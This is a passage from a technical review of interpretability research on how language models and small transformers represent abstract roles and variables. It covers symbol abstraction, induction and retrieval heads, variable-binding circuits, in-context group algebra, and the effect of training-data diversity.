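Abstractor: output = Σ aⱼ · sⱼ

Here aⱼ is the attention given to token j. In the Abstractor, sⱼ is a learned vector that doesn't depend on which token is there, so the output reflects only how the tokens relate to each other. Yang and colleagues suggest that some heads in ordinary language models learn to do nearly the same thing, using value vectors that encode a token's position within its example rather than its identity.

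Suppose the value vector is (1, 0) for the first position and (0, 1) for the second, and a head gives 90% of its attention to the matching token and 10% to the other. The output is (0.9, 0.1) at both the second "iac" and the second "ptest", although the two tokens are unrelated. In an ABB example, the output at the third token would be (0.1, 0.9). So in this task, A amounts to "same as the first token" and B to "same as the second".

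Transformers have no built-in equivalent of the Abstractor's separate value vectors, but they compare tokens by dot product, and their queries and keys are separate from their values. Yang and colleagues suggest that both features may make it easier to learn heads that turn tokens into abstract symbols.

### Changing the role or the token

To find the heads, Yang and colleagues patched activations from two kinds of source prompt into the original:

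| | Original | New roles, same answer | Same roles, new answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| First example | iac ilege iac | ilege iac iac | iac ilege iac |
| Second example | ptest yi ptest | yi ptest ptest | ptest yi ptest |
| Incomplete example | ks ixe | ixe ks | ixe ks |
| Correct answer | ks | ks | ixe |

The prompt with new roles follows the ABB pattern. Its examples still end in "iac" and "ptest", but these tokens now have role B. If a head's output at those tokens encodes only their identity, copying it into the original prompt should change nothing. If it encodes their role, the model should process the original as an ABB prompt and become more likely to answer "ixe". Because "ixe" is wrong for both prompts, this shift can't come from copying the ABB prompt's answer. Yang and colleagues patched head outputs at the ends of the examples to find abstraction heads, and at the final "^" to find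 symbolic induction heads.

The prompt with the new answer keeps the ABA rule but swaps "ks" and "ixe". The predicted role is A in both prompts, so patching a head that carries only the role should have no effect. Patching a head that carries the token itself should make the model more likely to predict "ixe". The researchers used this effect to identify retrieval heads.

The researchers scored each head by how far the patch moved the expected answer's logit relative to the original answer's. If the original answer "ks" leads the expected answer "ixe" by 4 points before the patch and by 3.5 after it, the head scores 0.5. The strongest abstraction heads scored about 0.5 and the strongest heads of the other kinds about 1, so a head could pass the test without changing the model's answer. They set the threshold with a permutation test that kept the chance of even one false positive among the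 model's 5,120 heads below 5%. Relatively few heads passed, and they mostly appeared in the predicted order, from early to late layers.

The heads' attention patterns also fitted the account. At the end of an example, abstraction heads attended to the first token in ABA prompts and to the second in ABB prompts. Symbolic induction heads attended from the final "^" to the ends of the examples, and retrieval heads attended to the token that the model had to repeat. The abstraction heads' attention was more focused in the second example than in the first, which is harder to explain by token matching alone because "iac" matches "iac" as well as "ptest" matches "ptest". Yang and colleagues think the heads benefit from the earlier example.

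### Role codes with traces of the token

Patching shows that a head's output matters but gives only a rough idea of what the output contains, so Yang and colleagues compared vectors from different prompts. If the vectors encode roles, different tokens with role A should have similar vectors. If they encode tokens, two instances of "ks" should have similar vectors even if their roles differ. The table shows how closely the similarities among the vectors correlated with each prediction.

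| Heads | Prediction | Queries | Keys | Values | Outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol abstraction | role | 0.30 | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| | token | 0.41 | 0.22 | 0.17 | 0.24 |
| Symbolic induction | role | – | – | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| | token | – | – | 0.19 | 0.03 |
| Retrieval | role | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| | token | 0.06 | 0.23 | 0.55 | 0.35 |

As predicted, abstraction heads use queries that mainly reflect the token and produce outputs that mainly reflect the role, while retrieval heads do the reverse. The abstraction heads' keys fit the prediction less well. A query containing "iac" can find the earlier "iac" only if the key there also contains the token, but the keys correlated more strongly with the role.

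Yang and colleagues tested whether the queries and keys of symbolic induction heads encode the preceding token's role, by analogy with ordinary induction heads, or the current token's position within its example. ABA and ABB can't distinguish the two, so this test used the longer patterns AABA, ABCB and ABCC. Position fitted better, with correlations of 0.63 for queries and 0.73 for keys, compared with 0.33 and 0.29 for the preceding token's role. These heads therefore seem to use position to determine where they attend, even though they copy a role.

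The outputs of the abstraction and symbolic induction heads also retained some information about the tokens. To check whether the role could be decoded in the same way for any token, Yang and colleagues trained a linear probe on one set of tokens and tested it on another with no overlap. The probe identified the role with 98.6% accuracy from the abstraction heads and 98.1% from the symbolic induction heads. So the outputs encode the role in a way that is shared across tokens, which meets the least demanding of the three tests of content-independence.

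When the model gave a wrong answer, its heads represented the roles less clearly. The correlation with roles fell from 0.52 to 0.47 in the abstraction heads and from 0.63 to 0.49 in the symbolic induction heads. Some errors may therefore start with a poor representation of the roles, but the comparison doesn't show whether the token traces are responsible.

Yang and colleagues also disabled the heads of each kind in order of their scores, and the probability of the correct answer quickly fell to zero. When they disabled random heads, or the lowest-scoring heads in the same layers, they had to disable almost all of the model's heads to get the same effect. This is good evidence that the model needs the heads for these puzzles. It doesn't show that the heads are specialised, because disabling them might damage many other abilities.

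### Induction heads and function vectors

Symbolic induction heads could just be ordinary induction heads. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* describes individual heads that copy repeated sequences and also complete patterns in which the earlier tokens are only similar to the current ones. It suggests that the same head might copy literally when it acts on the tokens directly and match more abstractly when it acts on the output of earlier layers.

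Yang and colleagues scored every head in Llama-3.1 70B on each kind of induction and found a correlation of only 0.11 between the two scores. They conclude that separate sets of heads perform the two kinds. This is probably true of most heads, but a low correlation across thousands of heads doesn't rule out a few that perform both.

The symbolic induction heads overlap much more with the heads that produce function vectors than with ordinary induction heads. A function vector is a model's representation of a task, such as giving a word's opposite, computed from the examples in its prompt. To find the heads that produce it, researchers shuffle the answers among the examples so that they no longer illustrate the task. They then replace one head's output with its average from intact prompts and measure how much the correct answer recovers. Heads' scores on this test correlated at 0.86 with their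 symbolic induction scores, so the two methods seem to find essentially the same heads. An earlier version of the paper gave similar correlations, 0.13 for ordinary induction heads and 0.82 for function vectors.

Function vectors are usually measured at the end of the prompt. When Yang and colleagues measured them at the last token of each example, the scores correlated with those for abstraction heads (0.47) but hardly at all with those for symbolic induction heads (0.06). The researchers infer that abstraction heads work out the task for each example separately and that symbolic induction heads combine the results.

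Wessel, in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, tested this link by intervening on models from three families. Adding function vectors to prompts without examples raised accuracy to as much as 86%. The vectors largely replaced the symbolic induction stage but depended on an intact retrieval stage. Wessel also found that the three stages already worked weakly when a prompt had too few examples for the model to answer reliably. The contribution of individual heads grew up to eightfold as the number of examples rose from one to ten.

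### Other models and harder analogies

The earlier version of Yang and colleagues' paper covered only one Llama model, while the later version covers 13 models from four families. With ten examples per prompt, all nine models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families performed almost perfectly and had all three kinds of head in the expected order. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* finds abstraction heads in a small model too, which makes it possible to study why they emerge.

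The four GPT-2 models, which are older and mostly smaller, did badly on the puzzles. They had very few abstraction heads for ABA and none for ABB. Yang and colleagues see this as further evidence that models use abstraction heads to solve the puzzles. But the GPT-2 models did have heads that passed the tests for symbolic induction and retrieval. If few or no abstraction heads were supplying those heads with roles, the tests must also detect heads that work in other ways.

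Yang and colleagues then tested Llama-3.1 70B on two harder tasks. In one, the model had to change a string of letters by moving the last letter forward in the alphabet (i j k becomes i j l) or the first letter back (j k l becomes i k l). In the other, it had to continue a list of synonyms or antonyms, such as "rich : poor", "fearful : brave", "energetic :". They found the same three stages in both tasks, but not always the same heads. The table shows how closely heads' scores on one rule or task correlated with their scores on another.

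| Comparison | Abstraction | Symbolic induction | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABA and ABB | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.83 |
| Next letter and previous letter | 0.33 | 0.57 | 0.94 |
| Synonyms and antonyms | 0.19 | −0.63 | 0.46 |
| ABA/ABB and letter strings | 0.20 | 0.42 | 0.43 |
| ABA/ABB and word pairs | 0.08 | 0.36 | −0.10 |
| Letter strings and word pairs | 0.08 | 0.34 | −0.05 |

The abstraction heads hardly overlap between tasks. For synonyms and antonyms, the symbolic induction scores are even negatively correlated, so heads that matter for one relation tend not to matter for the other. The tasks are similar mainly in the order of the steps.

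In the harder tasks, unlike the ABA puzzles, the answer isn't in the prompt, so the model must also change what it retrieves. A retrieval head can copy "k" but can't turn it into "l". In the letter task, patching the MLPs had an effect mostly in layers after the retrieval heads, which suggests that the model first retrieves the letter and then changes it.

### The same patterns in two vocabularies

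In Yang and colleagues' test for roles, the source prompt contained the same tokens as the original. This was necessary to separate role from token, but it didn't show whether a role code would work with entirely different tokens. In another version of Wessel's study, *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Compositional Circuit*, patches at the symbolic induction stage also worked between prompts with no tokens in common. This meets the second test of content-independence, which requires the code to work with other fillers.

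Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, compared whole layers instead of selected heads. They wrote the same patterns in two vocabularies that shared no words, so ABBA became "cat dog dog cat" in one and "oil pig pig oil" in the other. They measured whether each layer grouped the sequences the same way in both vocabularies, and found the similarity was highest in the middle layers. However, the comparison mixed patterns of three and four tokens, so a layer that encoded only length would also have shown some similarity.

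Zhang and colleagues avoided that problem in a second test, which used six patterns of four tokens each: AABA, AABB, ABAA, ABAB, ABBA and ABBB. Each prompt gave two examples of a pattern and the first three tokens of a third. They trained a probe on what each layer added to the residual stream at the last token, using prompts from one of two vocabularies, then tested whether it could identify the pattern in prompts from the other. Accuracy was again highest in the middle layers, where a similar probe became worse at identifying the last visible word. They report broadly similar results in five models from the Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 3 families.

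The three visible tokens narrow the six patterns down to two, since only AABA and AABB begin with AAB. A probe with no information from the examples could therefore reach 50% accuracy, compared with 17% for guessing among all six patterns. Accuracy above 50% requires information from the examples.

The depth of the effect fits Yang and colleagues' account of the symbolic induction heads, which also work in middle layers and at the end of the prompt. Zhang and colleagues did not examine the ends of the examples, where the abstraction heads work. Their evidence that the middle layers matter comes from disrupting models while the models solved school mathematics problems, so it doesn't show that models use the shared pattern code to complete patterns.

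### Are the roles symbols?

Yang and colleagues argue that these models reason with symbols they learned to construct. Their evidence is that a role has the same representation whichever token fills it (invariance), and that the model uses the role to find a token stored elsewhere (indirection). In their view, this counts against both the idea that language models only approximate the statistics of their training data and the claim that networks need innate machinery for symbols. But they think it partly vindicates Fodor and Pylyshyn, because the networks seem to learn to reason by developing a form of symbol processing.

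The token traces complicate the claim of invariance. In the earlier version of the paper, Yang and colleagues wrote that the model probably only approximates their three-stage account. They suggested that this might explain some content effects, in which a model reasons better about some subjects than others even when the logic is the same. The later version leaves both points open and adds probe evidence that part of each output represents roles more abstractly. No experiment in either version tests whether the traces cause content effects.

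People show content effects too. Yang and colleagues suggest that human symbols may therefore also be approximate, in which case requiring a perfectly abstract code would be too strict. *Symbols, neural networks, and mathematical intelligence*, which doesn't discuss their experiments, takes human fallibility as evidence that thought is not classical symbol processing. On that view, people and networks learn from external symbol systems, such as written mathematics, and internalise approximations of them. We would also expect an approximate role code if that view were right, so the token traces can't settle the dispute.

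The task's simplicity is a more serious problem. With only ABA and ABB, the model has to choose between repeating the first token and repeating the second. A head that outputs "A" and a head that outputs "repeat the first token" would give the same results in every patching test. The overlap with function vectors fits the second description at least as well, since a function vector represents a task. Classical symbols can also combine into larger structures, which these puzzles don't require. Yang and colleagues used patterns with a third role, C, but only to study the queries and keys of one kind of head.

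Whether an attention head counts as symbolic also depends on how strictly the term is defined. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) argues that even an ordinary induction head stores the previous token in a part of the residual stream that works "rather like a variable in a classical symbolic program". If indirection is enough, the simplest induction heads already count as symbolic, and the new heads differ because they store a role rather than a token.

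Some of the best evidence for symbolic structure comes from richer tasks. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, approximated the internal vectors of seven language models with a version of Smolensky's tensor products:

vector ≈ W(Σ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b

The formula multiplies each filler vector f, such as the one for "doctor", by a vector r for its role, such as "subject", and adds up the results. W and b then stretch and shift the sum to fit the model's own vectors. When McCoy and colleagues replaced a model's vectors with the output of this formula, the model's behaviour stayed largely the same. They could also edit the vector for "the clever doctor helped the lawyer" so that the model behaved as if the lawyer were the clever one. The formula also worked for combinations they had left out when fitting it, such as "scientist" as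 the subject.

This covers composition better than the ABA puzzles do, and it makes "symbolic" a reasonable description of how the vectors are organised. It reveals less about the steps a model takes to compute with them, which Yang and colleagues set out to explain. Their results support the narrower claim that the heads compute and use a role code that is largely, but not completely, independent of the tokens.

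### The limits of evidence from heads

Sawant and Krejčí (2026) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* that attention patterns indicate where information may travel, but not what it is or whether the model's output depends on it. Yang and colleagues combine these patterns with patching, similarity analysis and ablation rather than relying on them alone. Together, these methods provide good evidence that particular heads help solve the puzzles in roughly the proposed order.

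A retrieval head can turn A into "ks" only if the model has already linked A to "ks" in the incomplete example. This link is the most important step for binding. Yang and colleagues assume that the model makes it by adding something like a binding ID to the vector at "ks", but they didn't test this. The token with role A always comes first, so its ordering ID would work just as well.

The puzzles also fall short of the third test of content-independence, since their tokens, though random, come from Llama's ordinary vocabulary.

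## Small transformers trained to follow variables

Researchers who train a small model from scratch can control its data and save copies of the model during training to check when each part of a mechanism appears.

### Chains of assignments

Wu and colleagues trained a 12-layer transformer with 37.8 million parameters on 450,000 programs and no other text. Each program has 16 assignments and a query, and the answer is one to four assignments away from the queried variable. The other lines are distractors, as in this shortened example:

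```
b = 8
d = 2
q = b
e = d
k = q
z = q
#z:
```

The answer is 8. The variables d and e form a separate chain, while k branches off from the chain that leads to the answer. In early experiments with simpler programs, models learned shortcuts, such as answering with the number at the start of the longest chain. Wu and colleagues therefore made programs with several long chains and balanced the number of queries at each of the four depths.

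Accuracy rose in two jumps, which divided training into three phases. In the first 800 training steps, the model learned only that the answer is a digit, and it was right about 12% of the time. It then began to answer with the number on the first line, or sometimes the second, which raised accuracy to 56%. This often works because long chains tend to start early in the program. The second jump began around step 14,000 and eventually took accuracy above 99.9% on programs the model had not seen. Five more runs with different random seeds went through the same three phases.

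Wu and colleagues used activation patching to follow the number through the finished model. In the example, the 8 moves as follows:

1. Up to layer 6, the 8 is at its own token in the first line.
2. Heads in layers 6 and 7 copy it to the b in "q = b".
3. Heads in layers 7 to 9 copy it to the q in "z = q" and then to the z in the query.
4. Heads in layer 11 copy it to the final colon, where the model outputs its answer.

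One head in layer 8 helps with two steps of the chain, so the model seems to reuse the same operation instead of learning a separate one for each step.

For "q = b" to receive the right number, the vector at the 8 must encode that the 8 belongs to b. Wu and colleagues applied sparse linear classifiers to the vectors entering layer 6 and found 10 components that predicted the number on a line and 26 that predicted the variable to the left of the equals sign. Swapping only the number components between programs had the predicted effect in 92.17% of cases, and swapping only the variable components did so in 87.08%. The vector at the 8 therefore contains both "8" and "b", in largely separate subspaces.

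The model therefore stores the name itself next to the value instead of a binding ID, much like the direct binding that Feng and Steinhardt found in multiple-choice questions. Renaming b to m changes the stored name, and the model still answers correctly because it has learned to store and match m as well. All 26 letters occur in the training programs, so the study doesn't test new names. But when Wu and colleagues removed 10% of the letter-digit combinations from the training data, the model learned just as well and handled the missing combinations.

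### What the circuit leaves unexplained

The model never stopped using its early shortcut of answering with the first line's number. When the answer is on line 1, the model usually copies it to the final colon in the first layers, without following the chain. This causes errors when the program's length changes. With fewer than 14 or more than 17 lines, accuracy dropped sharply for answers on line 1 but stayed high for answers further down. Renaming the variables would not expose this shortcut, because it depends on the number's position rather than the variable's name.

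The traced route also explains short chains better than long ones. In programs with four assignments in the chain, the patching signal disappeared partway along the chain, although the model still answered correctly. The model also handled chains of up to 13 assignments if the answer was not near the top of the program. A 12-layer model that starts following the chain at layer 6 can't cover 13 assignments at one per layer, so it must follow long chains in some other way or find the answer without following every step. The latter is plausible because a 13-assignment chain leaves only three other lines in a 16-line program, and so few wrong numbers to choose from.

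The model doesn't seem to keep a running table of every variable's value. Linear probes at the end of each line recovered the full table less than 9% of the time, and the value of a single assigned variable about 31% of the time. Wu and colleagues conclude that the model moves only the information it needs.

Pretrained models are much worse at this task. In *Transformers Stop Thinking Too Early, and a Tiny LoRA Fixes It*, Jin, Deng and Wang (2026) tested 13 of them on similar programs with three chains each, and none reliably followed a chain of four lines. In Qwen3-8B, the value stayed at the first line until shortly before the output. Information about which chain each line belonged to moved down the program instead, but by default only by a few lines.

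Jin and colleagues then trained a small adjustment, with about 65,000 parameters, to the vectors entering one layer and left the model's own weights unchanged. Accuracy on 24-line chains rose from 15.5% to 99%. The pretrained layers could therefore follow long chains but didn't do so by default. They also follow chains differently from Wu and colleagues' model, which passes the number itself along, so a large model may not use the circuit found in a small one.

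Zhao and Du (2026), in *Syntax vs. Semantics*, propose a reason why the ability to follow variables appears late and suddenly. During training, the signal that would strengthen a head's attention to a token is proportional to the attention that the token already gets:

signal ∝ A, where A ≈ exp(−(s₁ − s₂))

Here s₂ is the attention score of the correct variable, and s₁ is the score of a common symbol, such as "=", that dominates the head's attention. If s₁ is 5 points higher, the variable gets only about 0.7% of the attention, and the signal is correspondingly weak. As the variable gains attention, the signal grows and learning speeds up.

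Zhao and Du blocked the training signal from punctuation and keywords in a small transformer trained on synthetic code, and the model learned to use variables sooner. Adding noise to the signal from the variables delayed this learning. Both results support their explanation that the two signals compete in that model. In Wu and colleagues' model, the plateau at 56% came from a shortcut based on line position, and nobody has tested whether the same competition kept the model there.

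### Symbols whose meaning changes

In Wu and colleagues' programs, the letters can stand for any digit, but the digits have fixed meanings. *In-Context Algebra* (Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025) removes fixed meanings altogether. Its task uses groups, which are sets with an operation that combines any two elements to give an element of the set and obeys certain laws. For example, the rotations of a regular pentagon form a group. Let p be a turn of one fifth, e two fifths, a three fifths, n four fifths and f no turn at all. Then pe = a, because one fifth plus two fifths is three fifths.

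Each training sequence lists 200 such facts, written with 16 letters, and the model learns to predict the result of each. The letters are assigned to elements at random for every sequence, so in the next sequence p might stand for a reflection of a square. The model can work out what p does only from the other facts in the same sequence.

When each symbol always has the same meaning, small models tend to learn a geometric solution. *Multiplication Beyond Groups* (2026) summarises earlier work in which models represent each element by periodic functions, combine these representations and score the possible answers against the result. For addition that wraps around, like hours on a clock, this amounts to placing the numbers on circles and adding angles. *Can small transformers learn the language of Coxeter groups?* (2026) notes two competing interpretations of how models multiply elements of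 more complex groups. All these solutions need each symbol's embedding to contain its place in the geometry, which is impossible if that place changes with every sequence.

Todd and colleagues found that a four-layer model could do the task anyway. To see how, they built sequences that a particular method could solve. The facts below use the pentagon, and the accuracies are for sequences of 50 facts.

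| Method | Facts given | Query | Answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | pe = a | pe | a | 100% |
| Copying with the order reversed | ep = a | pe | a | 98% |
| Recognising the identity | pf = p | af | a | 99% |
| Cancellation | pf = p, pp = e, pn = f, ee = n, ae = f | pe | a | 97% |
| Associativity | pp = e, pa = n, pn = f | ea | f | 60% |

The identity is the element that leaves others unchanged, here f. Cancellation works by elimination, as in Sudoku. In a group, p combined with different elements always gives different results, so pe can't be p, e or f, which are already the results of pf, pp and pn. The facts whose left-hand side ends in e rule out n and f in the same way. Of the letters that appear with p or e, only a is left, so pe = a. Associativity means that (pp)a equals p(pa), so ea = pn = f.

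A single head in the last layer does most of the copying. The probability of the target answer rose by 0.91 on average when this head's output from a sequence with a repeated fact was patched into a sequence without one. No other head had an effect above 0.08. If there is no exact repeat, the head copies from the reversed fact, even in groups where order matters and the reversed fact may give a different result. In those groups, the letter it promoted most after a reversed fact was correct only 32.5% of the time.

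To use the identity, the model combines two operations. One head raises the scores of both letters in the query, and the copying head lowers the score of the letter that earlier facts show to be the identity. Todd and colleagues could trigger this when it didn't apply by shifting the model's activations along the direction that separates identity queries from others, and inserting a false fact that made the first letter of the query look like the identity. The model answered with the second letter in 96.1% of cases.

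For cancellation, the model uses one subspace for the letters that belong to the group and another for the letters it has ruled out. Swapping either subspace between sequences produced the predicted answer more than 99% of the time, once the researchers excluded identity queries when fitting the second subspace.

Each subspace needs about 16 dimensions, one for each letter in the vocabulary, and probes found a nearly independent direction for each letter. The procedure is the same whatever a letter stands for, but it operates on letters seen in training. Todd and colleagues never used the letter a as the identity in training, and their probe for whether a had been ruled out was 77% accurate, compared with 81–87% for the other letters. They suggest that this gap in training may explain the lower accuracy.

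The model also generalized to some structures that were absent from its training data. It was almost perfect on three new groups with eight elements, even when the answer could not be copied. On quasigroups, which allow cancellation but need not be associative or have an identity, it answered at most half of the queries that ruled out copying, but accuracy reached about 100% with 50 facts on the subset that cancellation could solve. On magmas, which need not obey any law, accuracy was close to zero, as expected, since the facts give no basis for working out a missing one. These results suggest that the model learned methods that work wherever the relevant law holds. Its success on semigroups is harder to explain, because associativity is the only law they must obey and the model was weakest at using it.

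Like Wu and colleagues' model, this one learned in stages. It first learned which letters belong together, then copying, then the identity and cancellation at about the same time, and finally some associativity. The model generalised faster when sequences mixed more groups, and *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* likewise identifies varied training data as the main cause of symbolic mechanisms.

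### Binding and addition in one model

In *Assign and Add*, Exoo, Bietti and Sous (2026) studied a task that requires both matching variables by name and calculating with numbers whose meaning is fixed. They used a two-layer transformer with one attention head per layer. A typical problem gives c = 1 and b = 17, and the model must compute b + 19. There are 12 variables, and addition is modulo 59, so 30 + 40 = 11.

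The model solves b + 19 in three steps:

1. In the first layer, the token 17 attends to the b just before it and copies its identity. The "=" at the end of the problem attends to b and 19.
2. In the second layer, the "=" contains b and so does the vector at 17. The two match, and the head copies 17 to the "=" along with 19.
3. The MLP in the second layer adds the two numbers and produces 36.

The first two steps form a modified induction head, which passes the 17 to the MLP instead of outputting it as an ordinary induction head would. Exoo and colleagues showed that the MLP receives nearly the same vector whether a number comes from a variable or is written directly in the sum. When they bypassed the attention scores and gave the MLP the copied vectors for both numbers, it added 99.94% of all possible pairs correctly.

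The addition itself is geometric. For numbers n and m, the input to a neuron in the MLP closely follows the formula

cos(2πkn/59 + α) + cos(2πkm/59 + β)

where k is a whole number that sets how fast the waves repeat. The two kinds of solution therefore coexist in one small model, with geometry for the numbers and matching by name for the variables. Because the MLP receives the sum of two vectors, it can't tell b + 19 from 19 + b. That is harmless for addition, but subtraction would need a way to keep the order.

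To test unseen combinations, the researchers removed about 30% of the number pairs from training. If they removed the pair 1 and 3, for example, training included neither 1 + 3 nor c + 3 when c was 1. The model still got 99.4% of problems with the removed pairs right. During training, the researchers also kept some variables out of the first or second place in the sum, and the model got 99.6% of problems right when those variables appeared in the place they had been kept out of.

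The model learned to add written numbers in the first 5,000 steps. Between steps 5,300 and 5,400, it began to retrieve the values of variables, and accuracy on problems with variables rose sharply. But until about step 14,500, it failed completely when b was the second term, a position where b never appeared in training, so renaming a variable to b could turn a correct answer into a wrong one. The "=" attended less to b than to other variables, so the model often missed the number assigned to b. In another run, the late failure occurred when k was the first term instead.

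Exoo and colleagues also proved how training can connect the two circuits in a simplified model. They assumed that the first layer and the addition MLP already work, that all embeddings are perpendicular, and that each training problem has one variable. A single training step then adds this main term to the matrix that computes attention scores in the second layer:

Σ uᵥ(uᵥ + p)ᵀ

The sum runs over all variables. The vector uᵥ is the copied identity of variable v, and p marks the position of the "=". If these vectors have length one, the term gives a score of 2 to the number assigned to the right variable and 1 to every other assigned number. The model learns this because attending to the right number lets the MLP add correctly.

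The theorem shows how the match can arise, but the experiment only roughly meets its conditions. The theorem requires far more numbers and token positions than variables, and the trained model had 59 numbers but only 16 positions for 12 variables.

The formula also suggests that the model would favour a wrong number when asked about a variable that never occurred in training, if that variable's vector is perpendicular to the others. The sum has no term for the new variable, so the number assigned to it would get a score of 0, while the numbers assigned to familiar variables would still get 1. This is why generalising to unseen symbols, the subject of *To See the Unseen* (2026), is harder than recombining familiar ones.

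## Training data and the choice between symbolic and token-specific solutions

Wu et al. and Todd et al. designed their training data so that shortcuts would fail. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb varied the availability of shortcuts and checked which models still learned a mechanism that ignores names.

### Role vectors and the flip rate

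Their main task is a shorter version of the ABA and ABB puzzles, with one complete example followed by the first two tokens of another. After "cat dog cat sun pen" the answer is "sun", and after "cat dog dog sun pen" it is "pen". The words here stand in for arbitrary tokens. Most of the models were 12-layer transformers with about 90 million parameters.

Li and Webb averaged the vectors at the third token, where the rule first becomes clear, over 1,000 ABA prompts and over 1,000 ABB prompts made from the same tokens. In new prompts, they replaced one average with the other in every layer at once, much as Feng and Steinhardt had swapped binding IDs. The flip rate is the percentage of prompts for which the model then gives the opposite rule's answer, such as "pen" for "cat dog cat sun pen". A high flip rate means that the same change works for many different tokens, so the model must represent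 the rule in a form those tokens share. A low rate is harder to interpret, because a model could encode roles in a form that adding an average doesn't change.

### Four changes to the data

| What varied | Less diverse data | Flip rate | More diverse data | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training examples | 200 | near 0% | 100,000 or more | 100% |
| Role-token bias | 100% | near 0% | 0% | 98% |
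| Vocabulary | 50 tokens | 0% | 500 or more | close to 100% |
| Rules, with 100 tokens | 2 | 5% | 10 | 95% |

Role-token bias is the share of the vocabulary that fills only one role during training. At 50%, a quarter of the tokens appear only as A, a quarter only as B, and the rest as either. At 100%, a token's identity determines its role, so the model can find the rule without comparing tokens.

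The bias result is more informative than the result for the number of training examples. Models trained on only 200 examples memorised them and failed on new prompts, so they had no general solution to examine. The biased models scored close to the maximum on new prompts that kept every token in its usual role, so an ordinary test would not have distinguished the model with a flip rate of 98% from the one with a rate near 0%.

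The comparison of ten rules with two is harder to interpret because the patterns differed in length as well as number. The ten rules were five-token patterns, such as ABCBA, while the two were the three-token patterns ABA and ABB.

Li and Webb describe all four changes as increasing or reducing data diversity. But a fully biased vocabulary can have as many tokens as an unbiased one, and the main difference is whether the model needs to compare them. *When Does Synthetic Relational Data Teach Models to Use Relations?* (2026) separates diversity from the need to use relations in models trained on artificial databases. One set of databases varied more across tables than another (0.85 against 0.71 on the study's measure), yet the model trained on it hardly used the links between tables. Varied data may therefore help little if the model can predict without using the relation.

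### How a shortcut fails after renaming

Suppose "cat" and "sun" appear only as A in training, and "dog" and "pen" only as B. An ABA example then ends in "cat" or "sun", and an ABB example ends in "dog" or "pen". A model could learn to repeat the fourth word of the prompt when the example ends in "cat" or "sun", and the fifth when it ends in "dog" or "pen". This shortcut gets every training prompt right.

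Now swap "cat" with "dog" and "sun" with "pen" throughout. This is a correct renaming, so the pattern stays the same.

| | Original | Renamed |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | cat dog cat sun pen | dog cat dog pen sun |
| Rule | ABA | ABA |
| Correct answer | sun | pen |
| Shortcut's answer | sun | sun |

After the renaming, the third word is "dog", so the shortcut treats the prompt as ABB and repeats the fifth word. A model that compares the third word with the first two gets both prompts right.

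Li and Webb tested this by reversing the roles of all the exclusive tokens. With a vocabulary of 100 and full bias, models failed on the reversed prompts. Models with much larger vocabularies succeeded at every level of bias, even though the same shortcut would have worked on their training data. Memorising the roles of thousands of tokens is presumably harder than learning one comparison that works for all of them. The researchers also measured the flip rate on reversed prompts in the bias experiments, so the two measures partly reflect the same failure.

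Reversing every role can also miss a shortcut. If the model learned that "dog" goes with "pen" and chose its answer by group, it would correctly answer "pen" in the renamed prompt. Swapping only "cat" and "dog" would expose the shortcut, because the model would still answer "pen" when the correct answer was "sun".

Anand, Lepori and colleagues (2024), in *Dual Process Learning*, found a similar pattern in a small model that had to tell invented nouns from adjectives. They varied the share of words that could be either. When 1% of words were ambiguous, the model mostly memorised the class of the unambiguous ones. At 50%, it worked out the class from the sentence. At 10%, it tended to memorise the class of common words and use the sentence for rare ones. A model can therefore process a common name and a rare name differently in the same sentence, even if it gets both right.

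### Switching solutions during training

The flip rates for small vocabularies were measured when each model first reached 95% accuracy. When Li and Webb kept training the models with 50 or 100 tokens, the flip rate rose sharply. With 50 tokens, this took about 6.5 times as many steps as reaching 95% accuracy. The delay resembles grokking, in which a network generalises long after it has fitted its training data, but the model with 100 tokens already generalised to new prompts before its flip rate rose.

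A two-layer transformer with about 0.5 million parameters skipped the first phase. It took longer to solve the task, but its flip rate was already 96% when it did. Li and Webb suggest that it was too small to use the statistical solution.

Other models have moved in the opposite direction. *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2023) reported that the ability to learn from a prompt can disappear with further training, even when the prompt always contains the information needed. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2025) traced this loss in a two-layer transformer. Each prompt showed two handwritten characters with their labels, then another drawing of one of them. Because each character kept its label throughout training, the model could either read the label from the prompt or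 remember it.

Singh and colleagues swapped the two labels in the prompt to test whether the model used the prompt's pairing or the one it had learned in training. Early in training, it used the prompt's pairing. Later, it chose the label it had learned, though it still copied that label from the prompt. Only the first layer had changed much, as its heads had stopped attending to the previous token. The second layer still copied labels. The model kept using the prompt's pairing when the final drawing was identical to one in the prompt.

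Anand and colleagues found a related loss in pretrained language models. They replaced the noun and adjective in simple sentences with random vectors. Early in the training of the MultiBERTs, a set of models trained on books and Wikipedia, a probe could distinguish the vectors used as nouns from those used as adjectives, but by the end of training it did no better than chance. Pythia-1.4B likewise became worse at syllogisms with a random vector as one of the terms, while its accuracy with ordinary letters became almost perfect.

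These results seem to differ because memorisation was useful in Singh and colleagues' study but not in Li and Webb's. In Li and Webb's small-vocabulary experiments, any token could fill either role, so a token's identity did not indicate the rule. In Singh and colleagues' data, a remembered label was always correct. More training can therefore strengthen or weaken a mechanism that does not depend on token identity. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) tracked models across training time and data diversity, using 8 to 1,024 random sources of symbol sequences. The models' behaviour closely matched one of four strategies, two that memorise the sources and two that generalise.

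### Altered networks and a binding task

A transformer's design might also encourage it to learn roles. Li and Webb removed three features that seemed likely to help, one at a time, using a vocabulary of 10,000:

- Giving each position its own MLP weights left the flip rate at 100%.
- Using the same vectors as queries, keys and values also left it at 100%.
- Replacing the dot product in attention with a small neural network reduced it to about 90%, with more variation between runs.

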